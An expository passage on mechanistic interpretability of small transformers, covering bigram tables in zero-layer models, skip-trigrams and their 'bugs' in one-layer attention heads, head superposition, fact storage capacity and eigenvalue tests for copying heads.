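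This limit matters little for the most likely next token. Godey and Artzi (2026) proved in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give that token its correct probability, to any desired precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. For example, if all the unembeddings lie on a circle, an embedding that points at one of them makes that token the most likely, and lengthening the embedding raises the token's probability from 1/V towards 1, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The positions of the unembeddings on the circle then determine the other probabilities, which may be wrong. We should therefore trust the top entries of a column more than the entries for unlikely tokens.

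Which errors does training accept when there are too few dimensions? Older work on word embeddings answers this. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, studied the skip-gram method of the program word2vec, which gives every word w and every context c (a nearby word) a vector and trains their dot product to tell observed pairs from k random ones. With enough dimensions, the optimal dot product is

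w · c = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair, which measures how much more often the two words occur together than by chance. For a related method, noise-contrastive estimation, the optimum is log P(w|c) − log k, which is again the bigram table, except that the context need not be the preceding word.

PMI is the log-probability minus log P(w), where P(w) is the overall frequency of the output token w. A very common token such as "the" has a fairly high entry in most columns of D. Subtracting log P(w) from each token's row leaves the associations that are specific to the present token.

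When the dimensions are too few, Levy and Goldberg's optimum becomes a weighted fit in which an error on a frequent pair counts more than an error on a rare one. The zero-layer model's loss also gives frequent tokens more weight, since it weights column b by P(b). Levy and Goldberg trained vectors for 189,533 words on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and compared the training objective with its known optimum. With k = 1, the trained vectors fell short of the optimum by 31.4% at 100 dimensions, 29.4% at 500 and 7.4% at 1,000. A truncated singular value decomposition, which weights every cell equally, was slightly better at 100 dimensions but still fell short by 24.2% at 1,000. An unweighted low-rank fit to the bigram table is therefore a poor way to predict what a trained W_U W_E should contain.

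Pairs that never occur in the training text have a log-probability of minus infinity, so training keeps pushing their logits down and never reaches the optimum. How negative these logits become depends on how long the model trains and what its limited rank allows, so their values don't measure a property of the language.

*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, Villemonte de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested the effect of this limit by freezing several pretrained models and training new unembeddings of restricted rank on their outputs. The results hinted that the unembedding is not a major bottleneck in wide models but may hurt narrow ones, even when the vectors it receives are good.

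A model can also fail to learn a table that its rank permits. Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text repeats one token, so each token predicts itself and two dimensions suffice in principle. A transformer with a 576-dimensional stream learned this easily with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. With 131,072 tokens, it did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried, although each token occurred about 300 times. They attribute the failure to the backward pass, where W_U compresses the error signal from one number per vocabulary token to d_model numbers before it reaches the rest of the network.

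### Two vectors for every token

W_E represents the present token by what tends to follow it, while W_U represents each candidate next token by what tends to come before it. Two tokens with the same followers can share an embedding even if they appear after different words. Despite the name "unembedding", W_U does not reverse W_E. If it did, W_U W_E would be close to the identity matrix, and every token would predict itself. In the three-token example, the diagonal entries are −0.69, −0.23 and −0.37, so each token is less likely than average to follow itself.

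Some models use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, with W_U = W_E^T. This makes the direct-path table symmetric, so "Obama" after "Barack" gets the same logit as "Barack" after "Obama". A zero-layer model with this constraint could not represent word order properly, and a deeper model needs its other layers to correct the table.

Every transformer has a direct path, W_U W_E, but only in the zero-layer model does it have to account for all the bigram statistics. In deeper models, training fits the sum of all the paths, and a head that attends to the present token can add a bigram table of its own. If the heads already raise the logit of "Obama" by about 2 whenever "Barack" is the present token, the direct path needs to supply only the rest. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe W_U W_E in larger models as a kind of residual. They found that it often seems to hold pairs that no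 general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". A mismatch between W_U W_E and the bigram counts is therefore expected in a deeper model, but in a zero-layer model a mismatch larger than the rank limit explains is a sign of error.

### How the table forms during training

The log-probabilities describe the end of training. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) works out what the weights look like near the beginning. Its attention-only model has a residual stream as wide as the vocabulary. Each token enters as a one-hot vector, without an embedding, and a single output matrix replaces the product W_U W_E and turns the final stream into logits. Each layer has one head, with a query-key matrix, a value matrix and a learned score for each distance between positions.

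They showed that, early in training, every weight matrix is close to a combination of three statistics of the text. In the definitions, i and j are tokens and T is the length of the training sequences.

- The bigram matrix is B[i, j] = P(i) P(j|i) − P(i)/V. It gives the share of adjacent pairs that are "i j", minus what the share would be if all tokens were equally likely to follow i. In a collection of children's stories, the row for "red" has high entries for "ball", "car" and "dress".

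- The interchangeability matrix is Σ = B^T B. Its entry for i and j is high if both are frequent and tend to follow the same tokens, as "happy" and "sad" do.

- The context matrix Φ measures how much of the text before i consists of j. Its entry is (1/T) Σ_k (1/k) Σ_{m≤k} P(token k+1 is i and token m is j), with k running from 1 to T, minus a constant that makes each column sum to zero. It links "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

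After s steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the weights are close to the following expressions. The last column gives a bound on the Frobenius norm of the difference between the weights and each expression.

| Weights | Leading term | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | sη B | 3s²η² |
| Value matrix, every layer | ½s(s−1) η² Φ^T B^T | 12s³η³ |
| Query-key matrix, every layer | c_s η⁴ Q | 13s⁵η⁵T |
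| Distance scores, every layer | c_s η⁴ Δ | 13s⁵η⁵T |

Here c_s is 3·C(s,4) + 2·C(s,3), where C(s,n) is the number of ways to choose n items from s. The product ΣΦ scores how well each earlier token predicts the actual next token. To build Q, one centres these scores over the available sources, assigns each score to the pair of source and present token, and averages over the text. A head thus starts to attend to tokens that help predict what follows. Δ averages the same scores by distance instead of by token.

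The powers of η reflect the order in which the matrices begin to change. If all weights start at zero, the model gives every token the probability 1/V. The gradient for the value matrices passes through the output matrix, which is still zero, so only the output matrix changes in the first step, to exactly ηB. The value matrices follow in the second step and the query-key matrices in the third.

B is not the table of log-probabilities from the start of this section, because it contains the frequency of the present token. The gradient formula that Godey and Artzi use explains how one leads to the other. Gradient descent on the logits pushes the logit of c after b in proportion to

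P(b) · (P(c|b) − q(c|b))

While q is uniform, this is an entry of B. The push stops only when q(c|b) = P(c|b), whatever P(b) is. So a token's frequency affects how fast the model learns its column, but doesn't affect the final result if there are enough dimensions.

Suppose "of" makes up 2% of a text and "the" follows it a quarter of the time, while "Barack" is one token in a million and "Obama" follows it 90% of the time. After one training step, the entry for "of the" is more than 5,000 times larger than the one for "Barack Obama". At the optimum, the log-probabilities are −1.39 for "of the" and −0.11 for "Barack Obama". Reading an early checkpoint's table as conditional probabilities would therefore badly underestimate how likely "Obama" is to follow "Barack".

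Im and colleagues proved their result for full-batch gradient descent from zero or very small random weights, in models with at most √T/4 layers. The proof covers a number of steps up to the smaller of 1/(12Lη) and 5/(8η√T), where L is the number of layers and η is the learning rate. They tested a three-layer model with T = 200 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, keeping the 3,000 most common words. At their learning rate of 0.005, the theorem covers five steps. They trained for about 3,200 steps, or 100 passes through the data, so the agreement beyond the fifth step is an experimental finding.

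The trained and predicted weights nevertheless agreed very closely. Their cosine similarity, which compares direction and ignores size, never fell below 0.998 for any of the three kinds of matrix. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing among about 210. The model was still far from a good predictor, so these results don't show that the formulas describe fully trained weights.

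Removing the predicted part of the output matrix from this second model raised the loss to 8.29, which is worse than guessing uniformly. Removing it from the value matrices raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, but removing it from the query-key matrices raised the loss by at most 0.012. The formula for attention therefore describes weights that did not yet affect the predictions much.

Im and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model with MLPs and published checkpoints. They could not compare its weights with the formulas directly, so they compared the token-to-token correlations that each implies. The match was strong early in training, except for attention in the first layer. It then weakened gradually, starting with the earlier layers.

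A zero-layer model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices would not follow the formula for the output matrix exactly. If its initial predictions are nearly uniform, one small step changes D by approximately

η (W_U W_U^T B^T + B^T W_E^T W_E)

With random initial weights, W_U W_U^T and W_E^T W_E are noisy, low-rank approximations of the identity matrix, up to scale, so the first step adds a noisy, approximate copy of B^T. Adam probably also weakens the dependence on frequency by rescaling the updates.

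## Reading skip-trigrams from a one-layer model

In a one-layer model, each head's QK table determines where it attends, and its OV table determines how the attended token changes the logits. Two entries with the same source token, one from each table, describe a skip-trigram. If token a appears earlier in the text and the current token is b, the head changes the logit of c as the next token. The shorthand is "a … b, c", so "keep … in, mind" means that an earlier "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "in".

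Elhage and colleagues looked for skip-trigrams by starting from a source token. For one head and one source token a, the look-up has three steps:

1. Compute column a of the QK table and sort it. The largest entries belong to the destination tokens with the highest attention scores for a.
2. Compute column a of the OV table and sort it. The largest entries belong to the output tokens whose logits rise most when the head attends to a.
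3. Combine the top destinations with the top outputs. Each combination is a skip-trigram of this head.

Neither table would fit comfortably in memory if written out in full, but both can stay in factored form. Computing a column then takes little more than 3 million multiplications, so the look-up is fast.

### Comparing attention scores between destinations

Step 2 is safe because each arbitrary constant in the OV table is added to every entry in a column, which doesn't change how those entries compare with each other. Step 1 isn't safe, because it compares entries from different rows of the QK table, and each row has its own arbitrary constant.

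Suppose "in" gives "keep" a score of 5 and "at" gives it a score of 3. The look-up would rank "in" first. But if "in" also gives each of the other two tokens in the context a score of 4, while "at" gives them 0, then after the softmax "in" puts a weight of 0.58 on "keep" and "at" puts 0.91 on it, so "at" should rank first.

There are several ways around this, each with a drawback.

- One can start from the destination instead. Within a row, a score that is higher by 1 always means e ≈ 2.7 times as much attention, so the row needs no correction. This shows which sources a given token attends to, but it does not list everything that a given source does.

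- One can subtract each row's mean. In the example, the scores for "keep" become 0.67 and 2, which puts "at" first. However, the mean over the whole vocabulary counts a token that occurs once in a million words as much as "the".

- One can weight the competing tokens by their frequency P(s), replacing the score S[b, a] with S[b, a] − log Σ_s P(s) exp(S[b, s]). In a context of n typical tokens, the source a then receives a weight of roughly exp(corrected score)/n, provided that this is well below 1.

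- One can also divide each row by its standard deviation. This makes the rows look alike, but it discards real information, because a row with widely spread scores produces more concentrated attention.

The second and third corrections can differ a lot. For example, a destination might give "keep" a score of 4, "the" a score of 6 and every other token 0. The plain mean is close to 0, so subtracting it leaves "keep" at about 4. If "the" makes up 5% of the text, the frequency-weighted correction lowers the score for "keep" to 0.95. In a context of 20 tokens that includes both words once, "keep" gets an attention weight of 0.11. Without "the", it would get 0.74. The frequency-weighted score is the better guide for ordinary text, but computing it requires word counts as well as the model's weights.

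### What the 2021 tables contained

Most heads in the one-layer models of 2021 used much of their capacity for copying. In their OV tables, a source token raises its own logit and, to a lesser extent, those of similar tokens. Their QK tables limit this copying by giving high scores to destinations after which the source token could plausibly come next. An eigenvalue test classified 10 of the 12 heads in one model as copying heads.

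Elhage and colleagues chose their example source tokens to be interesting, but the destinations and outputs they listed for each source were the top entries. They also published uncurated lists of the largest entries for several models. The examples include the following:

| Source | Destination | Output | What the skip-trigram captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lambda" | "$\" | "lambda" | A command in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics |
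| "nbsp" | ">&" | "nbsp" | The HTML code for a non-breaking space |
| " Ralph" | "R" | "alph" | A name that the tokenizer splits if no space precedes it |
| "Israel" | "K" | "nes" | The beginning of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament |

The " Ralph" example depends on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats spaces. It usually attaches a space to the word that follows, so " Ralph" is a single token. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark, the name has no space before it, and the less common string "Ralph" is split into "R" and "alph". A head can handle this by attending from "R" to complete names that begin with R and raising the logits of their remaining letters. Some heads appeared to specialise partly in words that split this way.

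This is close to what an induction head does, since the model finds an earlier occurrence of a name and continues it, but it works only because the earlier occurrence is a different token that already contains the whole name. *Attention with Markov* notes that, in general, single-layer transformers cannot form an induction head.

Other entries also reflect the tokenizer. A run of spaces forms a single token, so one token can show how far a line of code is indented. A backslash is a separate token from the letters after it, so the model can use the backslash to predict that the next token begins a LaTeX command. Some entries make sense only to a reader who knows the subject, as with the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing a puzzling skip-trigram into a search engine and looking at the automatic completions.

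A few heads depended mainly on position. One attended to either the present token or the previous one, whatever the tokens were. We can learn little about such a head from its QK token table, but its OV table is still informative. When the head attends to the previous token, it adds that token's effects to the present token's, which gives a crude model of three-word sequences. When it attends to the present token, it adds to the bigram table.

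### The error built into a single head

The look-up combines any of the top destinations with any of the top outputs, and so does the head. For a fixed source a, its effect on the logit of c at destination b is

effect(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)

where f₁ is the attention weight and f₂ is the OV entry. The destination determines how strongly the head acts, but it has no influence on which outputs the head favours.

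Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose a head attends to "keep" with weight 0.5 from both "in" and "at", and the OV entries of "keep" for "mind" and "bay" are both 4. The head then adds 2 to the logit of "mind" after "in" and to the logit of "bay" after "at". But it also adds 2 to the logit of "bay" after "in" and to the logit of "mind" after "at", so it raises the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" just as much.

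Different OV entries would not help. Attention weights are never negative, so a head that favours "mind" over "bay" after "in" can weaken that preference after "at" but cannot reverse it. For a fixed source, if attention weights depend only on the destination, the matrix of effects (one row per destination, one column per output) has rank one, but the two phrases together need rank two.

Elhage and colleagues call these errors skip-trigram "bugs" and found them often in the expanded weights. They think the weights that produce the bugs probably still help the model overall, because the head improves predictions of the correct phrases more than it worsens predictions where the wrong ones are favored. They did not measure how much the bugs increase the loss.

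### Two ways to repair it

The direct path can repair much of the damage, because the bigram table does depend on the destination and output together. Suppose it gives "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at" a logit of 0, and the two wrong continuations −3. Alternatively, two heads can divide the work. One attends to "keep" only from "in" and raises only "mind", while the other attends to it only from "at" and raises only "bay". The logits are then as follows:

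| Continuation after "keep …" | One head | Bigram term | One head plus bigram term | Two heads, without bigram term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in mind" | +2 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| "at bay" | +2 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| "in bay" | +2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| "at mind" | +2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

The bigram term only partly corrects the error. Suppose the exponentials of all other logits after "in" add up to 50. Without "keep" in the context, the model gives "mind" a probability of 2.0% and "bay" 0.10%. With "keep", the probabilities are 12.8% and 0.64%. "Mind" is 20 times as likely as "bay" in both cases, but "keep" still makes "bay" more than six times as likely.

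The model could lower the logit for "bay" after "in" by another 2, which would bring its probability back to 0.09% when "keep" appears earlier in the text. But the bigram table applies to every text, so the probability in texts without "keep" would fall to 0.013%. Each time "in bay" occurred in such a text, the loss would be 2 nats higher.

Two heads avoid this problem, but they take up attention and low-rank capacity that the model could use elsewhere. Skip-trigrams that share a source but have outputs that depend on the destination are also harder to find, because a model can spread them over its heads in complicated ways. Researchers at Anthropic call them "OV-incoherent". For *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), they trained small one-layer models on random tokens in which certain OV-incoherent skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. When there were more of these skip-trigrams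 than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads.

The researchers first described this as superposition, the storage of more functions than there are units to hold them. Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), they reported a simpler explanation, that two heads are enough for a large number of these skip-trigrams, with no loss. Suppose the model should predict token 4 after token 1, and token 5 after token 2, but only if token 0 occurred earlier.

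- One head always attends to the present token and raises the continuation, so it predicts 4 after 1 and 5 after 2.
- The other head attends to token 0 if it is in the context and adds nothing to the logits. If token 0 is missing, the head attends to the present token and subtracts exactly what the other head has added.

Together, the heads make the prediction only when token 0 is present, because their two contributions cancel when it is absent. The split between heads was less clean in the trained models. Each head handled some of the skip-trigrams, and the researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word.

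The same trick would fix "keep … in bay" with a single head if the direct path replaced the first head. The bigram table would hold an extra 2 for "in mind" and "at bay", and the head would subtract 2 from both unless it attended to "keep". However, the head would have to be active in every text that lacks "keep", and the bigram table would no longer match the bigram counts. If the head put only 90% of its attention on the present token, it would subtract 1.8 and leave an unwanted 0.2.

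In this solution, the head adds nothing when it attends to "keep", so the OV column for "keep" contains only zeros. Someone looking up the effects of "keep" would find none, although the model predicts both phrases correctly. In the discussion of *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a commenter suspects that the researchers took longer to find the algorithm because they kept thinking of one-layer models as sets of skip-trigrams.

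### How a reading goes wrong

The tables of one head do not determine what the model does, and the cancelling head is an extreme case of this. If two heads each attend to a source with weight 0.5, OV entries of 4 and 0 for some output have the same effect as entries of 7 and −3, since both pairs add 2 to the logit. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero just because another head already produces the needed effect. A single head's entry, whether zero or large, therefore doesn't show whether the model has a skip-trigram. To find out, one has to add the OV entries of all heads, each multiplied by that head's attention weight.

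In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that ordinary models also spread functions over heads. They approximated an attention layer of an 18-layer model with 100,000 features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the approximation usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They call this a moderate update in favour of the idea. In an earlier toy experiment, Anthropic trained a model to match the combined output of five sparse heads with fewer heads, and that model also spread the functions of the five across its own heads.

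One response is to replace the heads before reading them. *Gated Attention Blocks* trains a modified attention layer to produce the same outputs as the original from the same inputs, with a penalty that favours sparse attention scores. On artificial OV-incoherent data, this method mapped each skip-trigram to a single modified head. Matching outputs on the training data does not show that the replacement works in the same way as the original, so a reader has to establish that separately.

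Correlations between tokens cause a similar ambiguity in the columns of a single OV table. Suppose "San" and "Francisco" always occur together, the head gives each a weight of 0.2, and together they must raise "Giants" by 1. The entries for the two source tokens could be 5 and 0, 2.5 and 2.5, or 8 and −3. In the third case, someone reading the table would conclude that "Francisco" makes "Giants" less likely. All three pairs fit the training text equally well, and their effects would differ only in text where one word appears without the other. The same problem arises in linear regression, where the coefficients of two correlated variables may have little meaning by themselves.

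A third source of error is competition for attention. In the earlier example, "keep" has a weight of 0.5 and adds 2 to the logit of "mind". If the context gains a token whose attention score is 3 higher than that of "keep", the weight on "keep" falls to 0.045 and its effect to 0.18, even though the new token isn't part of the skip-trigram. If the context instead gains a second "keep" with the same score as the first, the effect doesn't double. The two together get a weight of 0.67 and add 2.7 rather than 4.

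For this reason, the exact effect of a skip-trigram depends on every token in the context, so a one-layer model is not equivalent to a sum of fixed skip-trigram effects. A list of the largest skip-trigrams leaves out most of those tokens.

### Does a table with billions of entries count as understanding?

Elhage and colleagues raise this question about their own work. They compare reading their one-layer models to inspecting the coefficients of a giant linear regression, or to knowing what it means to query a large database. They think nothing about the algorithm remains mysterious, because every parameter now relates tokens to tokens. But they add that the tables are far too large for anyone to hold the model in their head, unless someone finds a good way to summarise them.

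Linear regression seems a better comparison than a database, because regression coefficients depend on one another, as attention scores do. A database record usually has the same meaning whatever else the database contains, but an attention score has meaning only relative to the other scores in its row, and its effect depends on which of the row's tokens occur in the text. The comparison with regression is still imperfect, because the attention softmax adds an interaction between tokens that a linear regression does not have.

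*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies a stricter standard by using a reading of the weights to prove how well a model performs. Its one-layer models have learned position vectors and a single head as wide as the residual stream. The proofs start by splitting the model into a direct path, a QK circuit and an OV circuit, then separate token contributions from position contributions. Running a model on every possible input would also prove its accuracy, but that proof would be as long as the list of inputs and would require no understanding. A short proof has to rely on regularities in the tables, so by this standard someone who has computed every entry but found no such regularities understands very little.

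### A one-layer model with eight tokens

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) studies models with a vocabulary of only eight tokens, so each QK or OV table has 64 entries, few enough to read in full. The task is a symbolic version of indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurred only once, "Mary". Earlier research traced this ability in GPT-2 small to a multi-step circuit of many heads.

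Each of Adhikari's sequences has a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a marker after which the model must give the other name. After "John Mary Mary" the answer is "John", and after "John Mary John" it is "Mary". Six names allow 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. The residual stream has eight dimensions, and the models have position vectors but no MLPs or normalisation. One head of eight dimensions has as many parameters as two heads of four.

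A zero-layer model gives each name a probability of 16.7%, since the final marker is the same in every sequence. A one-layer model with one head gives each of the two names in the sequence a probability of about 50%, but cannot distinguish the correct name from the other. A one-layer model with two heads reaches 100% accuracy.

A short calculation shows why one head gets stuck, assuming it treats all six names alike. Suppose it puts weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on the three name positions, and each name raises its own logit in proportion to its weight. For X to win after "X Y Y", w₁ must exceed w₂ + w₃. For Y to win after "X Y X", w₂ must exceed w₁ + w₃. Adding these conditions gives 0 > 2w₃, which is impossible. The best the head can do is ignore the third name and attend equally to the first two, which produces the tie that Adhikari observed. If every name lowered its own logit instead, the head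 would favour names that are not in the sequence.

A second head removes the obstacle because it has its own OV table. One head can attend to the first two names and raise their logits, while the other attends to the third name and lowers its logit. The two effects roughly cancel for the repeated name, and the other name's logit stays raised.

Adhikari's measurements broadly fit this account. He compared each head's output with the directions for the correct and incorrect names. One head's output was closest to the sum of the two directions, and the other's was closest to the correct name's direction minus the incorrect name's. When he gave all names the same embedding, the first head still attended to the first two names, and the second head attended mostly to the third name. The division was not perfect, because the second head's output also pointed partly along the correct name's direction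 and the sum.

Two of Adhikari's interpretations need qualification. The first is that skip-trigram models cannot solve the task. This is true if the skip-trigrams ignore position. Suppose each occurrence of a name adds s to its own logit and o to every other name's. After "X Y Y", X has s + 2o, Y has 2s + o and an absent name has 3o. X beats Y only if o is larger than s, and it beats the absent name only if s is larger than o. But if a name's effect can depend on its position, adding a fixed amount to the logit of each of the first two names and subtracting the same amount from the logit of the third solves the task without competition for attention.

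He also reports that the second head always attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated. In a one-layer model, this cannot hold for every sequence. The final marker's attention score for each of the first two names depends only on that name and its position, so the ratio of their attention weights is the same in "X Y Y" and "X Y X".

The attention maps, averaged over many names, can still look as he describes. Suppose the exponentiated attention scores are 3 for X and 1 for Y at every position. The weights for the three names are then as follows:

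| Sequence | First name | Second name | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| X Y Y | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Y X X | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| X Y X | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Y X Y | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

In the two sequences that repeat the second name, the average weight is 0.37 on the first name and 0.31 on the second. In the two that repeat the first name, the averages are swapped. The non-repeated name receives more attention on average in both cases, although the head does not compare names. This happens because when a high-scoring name occurs twice, its two occurrences compete with each other for attention.

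When Adhikari removed the position vectors, a two-head model still reached about 70% accuracy. By the calculation with s and o, a model that treats all names alike could not do this, so this one must have given different names different scores or effects. He also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which solved the task differently. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's query input lowered accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the value input and 27% for the key input. None of these experiments tests generalisation, because the training data contained every possible sequence and all sequences had the same form.

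### How many facts an attention layer can store

If OV tables work somewhat like a database, how many records can they hold? Wong (2025) studied this in *Paying Attention to Facts*, using facts made of a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Astrid born_in Singapore", where each part is one token. The model sees the subject and predicate and must predict the object, so each fact is a skip-trigram with no tokens between the source and the destination.

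The number of facts exaggerates the difficulty if the facts follow a pattern. Wong therefore arranges them in a three-way table, with a 1 for every true combination of subject, predicate and object and a 0 everywhere else. The rank of this table is the smallest number of products x(subject) · y(predicate) · z(object) that add up to it. Computing the rank is hard in general, but a simple upper bound is the smaller of two totals. The first adds up the number of different objects that occur with each predicate, and the second does the same for subjects. In Wong's example, eight facts about three people and two currencies have a bound of 6 and a true rank of 5.

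The logits of an attention layer for all pairs of subject and predicate also form a three-way table. Wong proves that its rank is at most

d_model + n_heads × d_vo × (number of predicates)

where d_vo is the inner dimension of W_O W_V. The number of predicates appears because each predicate can distribute a head's attention differently and so obtain different logits from the same OV table. As a plausible lower estimate, which he doesn't prove, he uses d_model + n_heads × d_vo.

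For the experiments, Wong generated 548 random databases with up to 200 facts, and 364 one-layer designs with up to four heads and a width of at most six. The models had no position vectors. He trained 3,947 random pairings of a design and a database for up to 2,000 passes through the facts and tested each model on the facts it had learned. How much a layer could store depended strongly on how sure of the answer it had to be:

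| Condition for a correct answer | Largest database the layers could memorise |
|---|---|
| The object has the highest logit | A rank bound of 80, for layers with an estimated rank of at most 10 |
| The object's probability is at least 0.75 | About 3 to 4 times the layer's estimated rank |
| At least 0.95 | About 1 to 2 times |
| At least 0.99 | Less than the layer's estimated rank |

The softmax is the main reason for the difference. As in a zero-layer model, two dimensions are enough to give any token the highest logit, but a high probability also requires that logit to exceed the others by a large margin. Wong notes that the models might also have needed longer training to reach 0.99. The databases had about 1.8 facts per unit of their rank bound, so at the 0.95 threshold a layer stored roughly two to four facts per unit of its estimated rank.

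The inner dimension of the value and output matrices mattered more for accuracy than that of the query and key matrices. Wong kept the sum of the two dimensions constant, which also fixes the number of parameters, and accuracy rose as dimensions moved from queries and keys to values and outputs. This makes sense if the OV table stores the objects while the QK table only determines how to mix the OV table's columns. The models were very small and learned artificial facts, however, and Wong left open whether smaller queries and keys would harm a model that has to learn ordinary language.

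The tests also covered only combinations that occur in the database, not meaningless prompts such as "Malaysia born_in". This makes the task easier, because a layer may put anything into the entries for untested combinations. If every fact in a database has the same object, for example, the layer can always predict that object and ignore both the subject and the predicate.

Finding a particular fact in the weights is difficult even in a model that someone has designed by hand. Wong gives an example with a single head that divides its attention equally between subject and predicate. Its OV table has these entries:

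| Source token | Effect on "Malaysia" | Effect on "Singapore" |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born_in | 0 | 2 |
| lives_in | 2 | 0 |

Bernard was born in Singapore and lives there, and Colin was born in Malaysia and lives there. Their entries of 4 outweigh whatever the predicate adds. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia. All the entries for "Astrid" are zero, but the model gets both facts right because they match the default answers for the two predicates.

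## Summarising tables too large to read

One head's OV table has 2.5 billion entries, which would take 79 years to read at one per second. But its rank is at most 64, so all 50,000 columns are mixtures of the same 64 columns, and a good summary could be short. Elhage and colleagues were optimistic that some matrix decomposition would provide such a summary, but did not think they had found the right decomposition. They concentrated on whether a head copies, because copying maps something to itself, which makes it suited to a summary in one number.

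### Three tests for copying

Let M be the OV table, where M[c, a] is the change in the logit of output token c when the head attends only to source token a.

The simplest test for copying is to check the signs of the diagonal entries. M[a, a] is token a's effect on its own logit, so a copying head should have mostly positive diagonal entries. In factored form, computing the whole diagonal takes 3.2 million multiplications, about as many as computing one column. The diagonal doesn't show whether attending to a token raises another token's logit even more.

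A stricter test is to sample tokens at random and count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. Elhage and colleagues also suggest counting a token if its own logit is among the k it raises most, since the same word may have several tokens that differ in a capital letter or a leading space. In a random table, a token would raise its own logit more than any other only once in 50,000 times.

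The third test uses the eigenvalues λ of M and their eigenvectors v, for which Mv = λv. We can read v, which holds one number per token, both as a mixture of source tokens and as a change in the logits. If λ is positive, the mixture raises the logits of the tokens it contains, in the same proportions.

Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries. Suppose an eigenvector v has a positive eigenvalue, and its entries are positive for plural words and negative for singular ones. Attention weights can't be negative, but they sum to one, so a head can shift attention from singular words to plural ones. If the shift is proportional to v, the logits change by a positive multiple of v, so they rise for plural words and fall for singular ones. A positive eigenvalue therefore means that there are two groups of tokens, and shifting attention from one group to the other raises the logits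 of the group that gains attention and lowers those of the group that loses it.

With a negative eigenvalue, each group lowers itself. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and typically arise when groups raise one another in a circle, as they would in a table where each day of the week raises the next. One can condense all the eigenvalues into a single score:

score = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and equals 1 only if every non-zero eigenvalue is real and positive. The numerator is the sum of the table's diagonal entries, since the eigenvalues of any matrix add up to its trace. The score is therefore positive exactly when the average diagonal entry is positive. Comparing the numerator with the denominator shows how much the eigenvalues cancel out when added together.

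The tests disagree even on very small tables. In the examples below, the tokens belong to a large vocabulary and all entries outside the small table are zero.

| Small table, by rows | Behaviour | Diagonal | Tokens that raise themselves most | Eigenvalue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0], [0, 1] | Each token copies itself | 1, 1 | Both | 1 |
| [1, 1], [1, 1] | Each token raises both equally | 1, 1 | Tied | 1 |
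| [1, 2], [2, 1] | Each token raises the other more | 1, 1 | Neither | 0.5 |
| [0, 0, 1], [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] | Each token raises the next in a circle | 0, 0, 0 | None | 0 |

Which result is right depends on what we mean by copying. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Such a head is still copying something, even though it may rarely raise the exact token it attends to. The eigenvalue test can detect this kind of copying, but counting the tokens that raise themselves more than any other token would miss much of it.

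### Removing the arbitrary constants first

Adding a constant to a whole column of the OV table changes its eigenvalues but not the model's predictions, because softmax cancels the constant. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the table [1, 0], [0, 1] has a score of 1. Subtracting 2 from every entry leaves the predictions unchanged, but the eigenvalues become 1 and −3, and the score drops to −0.5.

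Subtracting the mean row from W_U before the test solves this problem, because every column of M then has a mean of zero. It also makes the eigenvalues independent of the other arbitrary part of the table, the vector that one can move between a head and the direct path. Let C be the matrix that subtracts the mean. Subtracting the mean twice is the same as subtracting it once, so CM = C(CM). Swapping the factors C and CM leaves the non-zero eigenvalues unchanged, so CM and CMC have the same ones. Centring the columns therefore gives the same eigenvalues as centring both the columns and the rows. Centring the rows does change individual diagonal entries, so for the diagonal test one should also subtract the mean column from W_E.

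### Ten heads out of twelve

A score means little unless we know what chance would produce. Elhage and colleagues compare the OV circuit with a Ginibre matrix, whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers. Its eigenvalues are as likely to be negative as positive, and most are complex. A 64 by 64 Ginibre matrix has only about 7 real eigenvalues on average.

If we scale the entries so that the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius 1, the sum of the eigenvalues has a standard deviation of 1, and the sum of their absolute values is about 43. The score should therefore be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. This calculation is approximate because an actual OV circuit is a product of several matrices, but Elhage and colleagues found that the eigenvalues in their randomly initialised models seemed to follow the Ginibre pattern.

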